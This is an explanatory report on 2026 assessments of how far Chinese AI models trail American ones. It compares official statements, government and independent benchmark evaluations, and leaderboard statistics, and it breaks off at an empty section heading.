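# How policymakers in 2026 judge China's AI capabilities against those of the United States

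## The claim, who makes it and what is being compared

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT. In 2026 most officials in Washington made roughly the same claim, that China's AI is very advanced but trails America's. President Donald Trump said in January that America led, the US intelligence agencies published a more guarded version in March, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated the claim around Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

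They agreed much less about how far China trails. Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia and wants to sell more chips to China, said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that a Chinese company needs roughly six to 18 months to match the best new American model. Tuquero (2026) collected both estimates for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*.

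Policymakers who cite the same gap can draw different conclusions about what to do. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, said that Chinese models were three to six months behind. He argued that export controls (US limits on sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and computing services to China) might therefore backfire if they were too strict. In an August 2026 letter, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, cited the same three-to-six-month gap as a reason for the government to test Chinese models more thoroughly.

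### Models, scores and months

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. For example, Opus 4.8 was the American company Anthropic's flagship until June 2026, and by mid-July a Chinese model had finished ahead of it in a public ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok) are also near the front. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). Baidu and Tencent build models too.

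The two groups mostly differ in how they release their models. A trained model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay to send it requests. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, though OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. DW (2026) links the Chinese preference to American limits on high-end chips, which pushed Chinese firms towards open models built on "good enough" technology.

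Open models can be large and expensive. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters by the company's count. That makes it too big for an ordinary laptop. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), pointed out that it has to run on sophisticated chips in the cloud, almost all of them from American firms.

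The divide between open and closed models is nearly the same as the one between Chinese and American models, so people easily mistake one comparison for the other. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's testing body, reports that in AISI's 2025 tests open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by 6 to 10 months. That gap is a rough guide to how far China trails, but it would shrink immediately if an American lab published the weights of its best model.

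Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. It is the least disputed part of the American lead. McGuire told PolitiFact that American companies have a large advantage in the quality and quantity of the chips they can make.

Most arguments about the gap rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. If the questions are public, a model may have been trained on them, so some testers keep a held-out test, whose questions they do not publish. The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test at the same time, and it depends heavily on the test. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring. On problems from a 2024 university-run mathematics competition, both models scored 96%. On GPQA-Diamond,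 a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's 96%. On PortBench, a held-out test in which the model has to rewrite software tools in a different programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. The gap was therefore 0, 6 or 34 percentage points, depending on the test. This is partly because a test can't show much difference between two models that both get nearly everything right.

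The other common measure is the lag in months, meaning the time since the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about that old.

The gap in scores can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. Suppose the leader gains 50 points a month on some scale. A follower eight months behind trails by 400 points. If the leader's pace doubles and stays there, the same eight-month lag eventually equals 800 points. Two officials looking at the same models can therefore both be right when one reports that China is keeping up and the other reports that it is falling further behind.

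Both measures also cover only models that outsiders can test, and American and Chinese labs both have unreleased systems. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security publication, that the real gap could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### Chinese releases, January 2025 to August 2026

A handful of releases did most to move opinion in Washington.

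- January 2025: DeepSeek R1. It was cheaper than similar American models, and it upended stock markets around the world, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).
- 6 November 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.
- April 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, which then became the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated.
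- 16 June 2026: GLM-5.2, from Z.ai.
- 16 July 2026: Kimi K3. Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July.
- 14 August 2026: GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai, the most recent Chinese model in NIST's list of notices (NIST is the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs).

The list is selective, but it suggests that China's progress is not due to one exceptional company alone. In 2025, people often used "Chinese AI" to mean DeepSeek. By summer 2026, three firms had made headlines at different times, and CAISI had already noted in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level. American labs also kept releasing models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but the model had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

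### What American officials said

Trump said at least three times between 13 and 21 January that the United States was far ahead of China in AI: to a television interviewer, at Mar-a-Lago and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He did not say on any of these occasions how he was measuring the lead. Tuquero rated the statement "Half True" because the United States did lead, but industry leaders and specialists put China only a few months behind in what models can do. On 13 January, the day of the television interview, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, with restrictions. Believing that the lead is huge would give Trump less reason to worry about such a sale.

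The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) was more careful in its Annual Threat Assessment, the yearly unclassified account of dangers to the country. It described an American "leading position" in AI innovation but did not estimate the lead in months. It named China as the strongest competitor and said that China aims to take over as world leader by 2030, a goal the agencies had also reported in 2025. It also warned that the "robust progress" of other powers was challenging American economic and security advantages. The assessment gave AI far more room than the two previous editions did, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). When Tulsi Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, she kept the judgment that China is the most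 capable competitor but left out the one about America's leading position.

CAISI, like NIST, is part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. In July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a first comparison, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found the model well behind the best American ones, but they had tested only its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they called the results preliminary.

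| Who, in 2026 | Original wording | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, 21 January | "We're leading China by a lot" (Tuquero) | AI in general, with no measure given |
| David Sacks, White House AI czar, 21 January | "I still think that the U.S. is in the lead" (Tuquero) | Models and chips; Sacks granted China an advantage in power generation |
| Intelligence agencies, March | China is "the most capable competitor in the AI space" (U.S. Intelligence Community) | National standing, with no figure in months |
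| Treasury Secretary Bessent, May | "because we are in the lead" (The Cipher Brief) | AI in general, as the reason China was willing to talk |
| Commerce Department testers, with UK AISI, July | Kimi K3 is "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" (UK AISI and CAISI) | One model's hacking ability |

Only the last row reports a test. The others are judgments, and Bessent's was also a negotiating position.

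### Who does the measuring

This report mentions CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, more than any other body. Commerce Secretary Lutnick re-established the former US AI Safety Institute under that name in June 2025, and NIST's newest notices call it CAISSI. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also writes chip export rules, so the department has a stake in how large the gap between American and Chinese AI appears. Lutnick has drawn political credit from CAISI's results before. When CAISI compared American models with DeepSeek's in 2025, he wrote that "DeepSeek lags far behind" and thanked Trump for the administration's AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

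That does not make the scores wrong. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand rather than picking them by result, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Political pressure seems more likely to affect what CAISI publishes than how models score. Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced out two CAISI directors within months, one of them four days into the job, and had blocked some model assessments. Khanna is an opposition politician, and the letter relies on journalists for these points. Khanna also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda, which is easy to check. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes such results, and those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 do not.

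UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's equivalent. Britain has less at stake in whether America or China leads, so the institute's endorsement makes a joint finding more credible. But the institute is not wholly independent of the American side. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' cooperation.

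Two congressional bodies have the job of looking for threats from China, so it is no surprise that they find some. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, includes a chapter on what the commissioners call China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws. The House Select Committee on China, made up of elected members of both parties, concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had built its technology at least partly on restricted American chips. Neither body mainly tests models, so their work is more useful as evidence about chips, companies and Chinese policy than for estimating how far China is behind.

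Outside government, people most often cite Stanford University's AI Index and Epoch AI. The Index is a yearly survey of global AI progress by academics at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They have no model to sell, but the 2026 edition came out in April, so it doesn't cover that summer's developments. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks models and runs its own benchmarks. It estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. OpenAI paid for one of Epoch's benchmarks, the mathematics test FrontierMath, though this has no obvious bearing on the estimate.

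### How far behind, and at what?

People who follow Chinese and American AI closely tend to hold one of three views. The most common in government is that China trails the United States by several months and has to work hard to stay that close. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, McGuire estimated the gap at six to eight months and argued that the company had needed American chips and the outputs of American models to get that close.

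Others concluded from the same release that the gap had almost closed. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone and that policymakers could no longer take comfort in earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. In September, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile".

The remaining answer is that the best model is the wrong thing to compare. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argued in The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to work fastest, with better data and a greater willingness to rely on them. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, raised a commercial concern in a July letter to Lutnick. He accepted that the United States leads in the most advanced closed models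 but was worried that American companies were increasingly building on Chinese models.

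## The case that China trails by several months

Officials who say that China is several months behind usually get the figure from specialists. Some of these specialists testified on 16 April 2026 at a House Select Committee on China hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the committee that China's top models lag behind the American frontier by "several months or more" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). He found a clear American lead across common benchmarks, including those for mathematics, coding and carrying out long tasks without help.

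Another witness, Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, was more exact, testifying that China's frontier capabilities are "generally considered to be about seven months behind" (Rosen, 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*). His wording suggests that he was repeating the prevailing estimate rather than making a new one. Seven months is also Epoch AI's published average, so the two figures are probably not independent. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, gave a wider range of three to 12 months in a 2026 report, which Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents in Chinese.

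Chan attributed the lag mainly to chips and money. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the same hearing that compute is the most important input to winning the race.

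Chan thinks this large handicap hasn't put Chinese labs years behind partly because scarcity pushed them to get more out of each chip. They rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only some of a model's parameters work on each piece of text. DeepSeek found a way for a model to relate the parts of a long text to one another with less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to calculate with very low-precision numbers, which take up less memory. American labs use such techniques too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research because Chinese labs have less choice. Chan also lists smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as likely reasons why Chinese labs have stayed close.

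None of this tells us whether the lag is four months or 12. For that, people mostly turn to CAISI and Epoch.

### CAISI's evaluations in 2025

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models and assess international competition. The centre still has that job under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first results in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which covered security and censorship instead of ability. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

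CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in December, with a similar pattern. The model roughly matched GPT-5, then four months old, on a test of general knowledge and scored slightly higher on one set of competition mathematics problems. It solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

Both evaluations compared scores test by test. This shows which model is ahead, but the scores are hard to convert into a single estimate of the lag, particularly when the trailing model is level on some tests and far behind on others. CAISI therefore combined its results into one rating per model when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

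### How CAISI arrives at eight months

The evidence is a large table of passes and failures. CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: three in mathematics, two each in software engineering and the natural sciences, and one each in hacking and abstract reasoning. On tests where a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, CAISI gave every model the same supporting software and the same limit on how much text it could read and write. Otherwise, a model might score higher just because its testers let it work longer.

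To chart American and Chinese progress over time, CAISI pooled results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 has results for only nine of the 16, so the method has to compare models that were tested on different sets of benchmarks.

Exam boards have had this problem for a long time, and CAISI borrowed one of their solutions. Item Response Theory, or IRT, is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the models are the students and the individual tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability, θ (theta), and each task has a difficulty, δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is

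*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer looks for the values that best fit the whole table of results. A task that even strong models fail gets a high δ. A model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ, even if it never took the easier tests.

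This is the simplest version of IRT, known as the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. It assumes that what is hard for one model is hard for all of them. That can't be quite right, since V4 nearly matches the best American models in mathematics but trails them badly in abstract reasoning. CAISI chose this version because it is easy to work with and predicts results well, but the resulting rating averages over a model's strengths and weaknesses.

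The average also depends on the weights. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. If V4's nine tests were the only data, the single abstract reasoning test would make up 20% of the total and each of the three mathematics tests under 7%. V4 does best in mathematics, which would have made up a third of the total if all nine tests had counted equally. V4 would then presumably have come out closer to the American models.

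### From ratings to odds

CAISI reports ability on an Elo-style scale, named after the rating system for chess players. A given difference in points between two models always corresponds to the same ratio between their odds of success. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of three to one.) This works because the formula above implies that a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels out the difficulty δ, so the ratio is the same for every task.

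On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds. For GLM-5.2, CAISI instead said that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which is nearly the same, since tripling twice multiplies them by nine.

CAISI rated four models in its V4 evaluation. The last two columns below follow from its ratings.

| Model | Rating, with 95% margin of error | Odds of success compared with V4 | Success on a task that V4 solves half the time |
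|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1260 ± 28 | 12 to 14 times | about 93% |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 ± 27 | about 3 times | about 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 ± 46 | about 0.75 times | about 43% |

The first row comes from the 460-point difference between the two ratings, which is 2.3 steps of 200 points. The odds of success triple with each step, so GPT-5.5's odds are three to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's. The later description of the scale gives ten to the power of 1.15, or about 14 times. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The margins of error on the two ratings widen the range to roughly 10 to 18 times.

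The effect of the same 460-point gap depends on how difficult the task is for V4. On tasks where V4 succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60% of the time. If V4's success rate is 95%, GPT-5.5's should be more than 99%, a difference a user would hardly notice, so someone who gives both models routine work could honestly report that they are equally good.

The figure of 12 to 14 is the ratio of odds on a single task of a given difficulty, not on a whole benchmark, and it holds only as far as the one-parameter model is right. On the abstract reasoning test, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 scored 46%, so the ratio of odds was only about four. Part of the reason is that a benchmark includes tasks that both models almost always solve and tasks that both almost always fail, which bring their average scores closer together.

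### From odds to months

A rating still isn't a lag. The eight months come from the match with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

CAISI also drew a straight line through the ratings of successive American frontier models, and another through the Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that, for such lines, a model counts as a frontier model only if it is rated higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines begin with OpenAI's o1, because that is when frontier models started to reason through a problem before answering. On the V4 chart, the Chinese line is again roughly eight months behind the American one, so V4 was about as far behind as Chinese models had typically been. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reads the same chart as showing a widening gap, and objects that independent measurements show a roughly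 constant one.

The ratings also give a rough idea of the American pace. If GPT-5 rates about the same as V4, the best American models gained about 460 points in eight months, or 55 to 60 points a month. At that pace, V4's margin of error of 28 points equals about two weeks either way. The choice of tests matters far more. Using the benchmarks DeepSeek selected and reported shortens the estimated lag by six months, because on those V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old at the time.

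### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

CAISI published its next general evaluation of a Chinese model on 17 July. It found Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. CAISI did not estimate the model's lag, but the dates imply about six months.

China may have gained two months on the United States between April and June, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. CAISI matched V4 with an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. Yet in the results CAISI published with the assessment, V4 and GLM-5.2 are within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests of software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 has a noticeable advantage only in hacking.

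The set of tests changed between the two evaluations. The new trend chart used 15 benchmarks, and none of those described in the appendix measures abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. CAISI also added a new hacking test. Dropping one of the follower's weakest areas tends to narrow the measured gap, so some of the improvement from eight months to six is probably due to the change in tests. The two results are better read together, as a lag of six to eight months in the first half of 2026.

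Another reason not to make too much of a two-month difference is that the lag depends on when it is measured. CAISI measures it as of the day a Chinese model comes out, when it is shortest. It then grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears. V4 was eight months behind in April. If no Chinese lab had released anything stronger by June, the lag would have been ten months, even if neither country had become worse at building AI.

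### Epoch's index

Epoch AI bases its seven-month average on a longer series. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of its index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that models from different years can be compared. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them, so a point on this index represents a much larger difference in capability than a point on CAISI's scale.

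The data behind the seven-month figure end in December 2025 and show how a lag can build up. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. Four Chinese models from three companies, released between July and December, scored between 144.6 and 145.3, so eight months after o3, China still had no model that clearly matched it. Meanwhile, the American model Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November, widening the gap from about two points to nearly nine.

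These scores are not accurate to the decimal place. The uncertainty range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the highest-scoring of the four Chinese models, is about 140 to 153, and at the top of that range it would have been ahead of GPT-5. The long series is more convincing than any single comparison, because errors could produce an American lead three years running only if they consistently favored American models.

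In May, Epoch AI reported a shorter lag for early 2026, though between slightly different groups. The best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If the best open-weight models in those months were Chinese, as seems likely, China's average lag on this index was four months at most. The average gap was eight points, which Epoch compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

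CAISI described nearly the same gap in capability. It placed V4 level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 had the highest rating in its table. The two institutions therefore roughly agree on how much worse the best Chinese models were, but CAISI put the lag at eight months and Epoch at four. The estimates differ partly because CAISI's describes one model at its release, while Epoch's is an average over several months and models. The frontier also rises unevenly, so the same difference in points can correspond to different numbers of months.

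Epoch AI's own trend shows that converting points to months is imprecise. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, more than twice the rate for models that do not reason. At that rate, an eight-point gap should equal about seven months. It would equal only four months if American models had been gaining about 24 points a year.

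The leading American models may well have started improving faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. A steady gain of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have led to about 168. The other leading models that autumn were also American. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in joint first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

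### How old the estimates are

By December 2026 the official American estimate from CAISI, that China was six to eight months behind overall, was out of date because it relied on models from April and June. NIST's list of notices shows no general evaluation of a Chinese model after GLM-5.2. CAISI has since assessed two stronger Chinese models, but it tested only the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, and its September assessment of GLM-5.3 was also about cyber capabilities, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

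Both countries have released better models since then, so the lag could have grown or shrunk. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, suggested in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. That forecast is about the supply of chips and data, and nobody has tested it on a model yet. A nine-month lag would still be well within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch has recorded since 2023.

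## The case that the gap has almost closed

The best-known version of this claim is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, quotes a slightly softer line from Stanford's summary, that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

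The conclusion spread widely. The September Associated Press story that quoted Samm Sacks also reported that China seemed to be erasing the American lead this year. ABC News's copy of the story shows that the reporters were referring to Stanford's index, so it is not a second measurement. Stanford's own comparison relies on a single leaderboard, Arena.

### How Arena rates models

Arena is a website where people compare AI models. A visitor types in a question or request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings on an Elo-style scale, on which beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

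In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503. The top Chinese model was Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, at 1,464. The probability that a voter prefers the first model's answer depends only on the difference *d* between the ratings:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a difference of 39 points, 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, so *P* is 1/1.80, or 56%. Leaving ties aside, voters would choose the American answer about 56 times out of 100. Someone who tried a few questions on each model would struggle to tell which was better.

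The table shows how this has changed. The ratings up to March come from Stanford HAI and Rogelberg. Those for mid-November come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column follows from the formula.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference | Votes for the American answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4, over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | about 85% or more |
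| February 2025 | OpenAI's o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek R1, 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| November 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 | 56% |

China had done nearly all of its catching up by February 2025, when DeepSeek R1 was practically level with the best American model. The gap was wider a year later, and it was the same size again in November. Arena's results support the claim that the gap is small, but they don't show that it is still shrinking.

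The gap on Arena looks larger when measured in months. Claude Opus 4.6, the American model that led in March, still had 1,503 points in November, 15 more than Kimi K3. No Chinese model had yet caught up with it, so on this leaderboard China was at least eight months behind.

That figure isn't very reliable either, because the general leaderboard barely reflects recent progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch's index in November, had the same Arena rating as Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company. Yet on Arena's separate leaderboard for agents, Fable 5.2 was far ahead of every other model. Many of the questions people type into Arena are presumably easy enough for both models to answer well, so people vote according to taste. IT之家 notes that the ratings reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that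 a high place on Arena may partly reflect how well a developer has adapted its model to Arena.

Arena shows that ordinary users would barely notice the difference between the best American and Chinese chatbots. That matters more to companies selling chatbots than to an official who wants to know which country's models can do the hardest work.

### Where the 2.7% comes from

Stanford HAI also gives the March gap as 2.7%, a figure that news reports often repeat. This is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. Dividing by the American model's rating gives 2.6%. The index is inconsistent about which rating it divides by. It gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place, dividing by the higher rating, and as 3.4% in another, dividing by the lower.

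Neither percentage means much, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, voters would still prefer the American answer 56% of the time, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%.

Readers can also easily misread the figure to mean that Chinese models are 97.3% as capable as American ones, so the 56% is the better number to remember.

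### Kimi K3 and "a matter of weeks"

The strongest evidence for Stanford's conclusion came three months after the index, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes its 2.8-trillion-parameter model as the first open model of that size. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed two American models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance, but the margins were often small. K3 came first on two of the eight coding tests that Moonshot reported and beat one of the two American models on five others. It did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 43.5% to Fable 5's 53.3%.

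Moonshot's comparison may slightly overstate how well K3 performs against Fable 5. When Fable 5 refused a request because of Anthropic's usage policy, the older Opus 4.8 could answer in its place, so some of Fable 5's scores may be lower than it could have achieved alone. Moonshot also admitted that K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two American leaders.

*Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that only the same two models ranked ahead of K3 in Artificial Analysis's July ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that the usual estimate of six to eight months was out of date. He wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

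This reasoning is sound but not conclusive. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and K3 beat it in July. If the first American models better than K3 were only weeks old when it was released, then K3 was only weeks behind. CAISI used much the same method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. But after K3 came out, McGuire still put the gap at six to eight months, so specialists did not agree on which American model K3 had really matched.

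K3 also took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, the parts of a website or app that users see. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year". It also quotes the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who thought the response to K3 was an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek's model in early 2025.

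The timing also surprised people who build American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to come this close for at least another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Even if China was still behind in July, well-informed Americans had underestimated how fast it was moving, which supports the view that estimates of the lag tend to be wrong.

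In Washington, the release turned a debate about measurement into one about policy. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes three questions that officials and analysts were trying to answer:

- how tightly to control access to the best American models
- whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States
- how to get other countries to use American AI

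Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Axios pointed out that the obvious responses conflicted. Tougher safety rules could slow American labs just as China sped up, while restrictions on Chinese models might protect American companies at home but lose them users abroad. The Next Web reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that within a week, American officials had also floated sanctions over alleged model theft.

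K3 was a few weeks behind the American models when it came out, but the Americans rebuilt much of their lead over the next two months. New models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI soon pushed K3 down from near the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking. In November it was 22nd on the front-end leaderboard it had led in July.

### Bloomberg's shrinking percentage

Stanford's figures show a small gap, but a series from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, shows one that kept shrinking in 2026. In that series, the best Chinese model's shortfall averaged 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026, but was 9% in May and 6% in June, a figure that predates Kimi K3. By October the gap was about 3%, the lowest on record, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

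The scores come from LiveBench, which has advantages over Arena for this purpose. Its makers update the questions often, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Every question has an objectively correct answer and a program marks the responses, so a model can't gain points through an agreeable style.

Bloomberg Intelligence appears to divide the difference in scores by one of the scores. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of either score, which rounds to 3%. A percentage is at least meaningful here because a model that gets everything wrong on LiveBench scores zero, whereas Arena's ratings have no real zero.

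Comparing the two scores makes the gap look smaller than comparing the marks each model lost. If the scores are read as the share of marks earned, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9% of the marks and Anthropic's lost 16.6%, so the Chinese model lost about 14% more. Both comparisons are correct, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a model will fail.

The series also compares only each country's best model. V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who wrote the report, judged that DeepSeek's performance was now comparable to that of leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, but warned that such rankings keep changing. He was writing about market share, and customers may not need more than comparable performance.

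A fall from 15% to 3% within a year is nonetheless the best evidence that China was gaining ground. It covers several months and several Chinese models, and a model's style is less likely to raise its score on this benchmark than on Arena. But it reflects performance on one set of questions, and results on a harder set were very different the same autumn.

### Results since September

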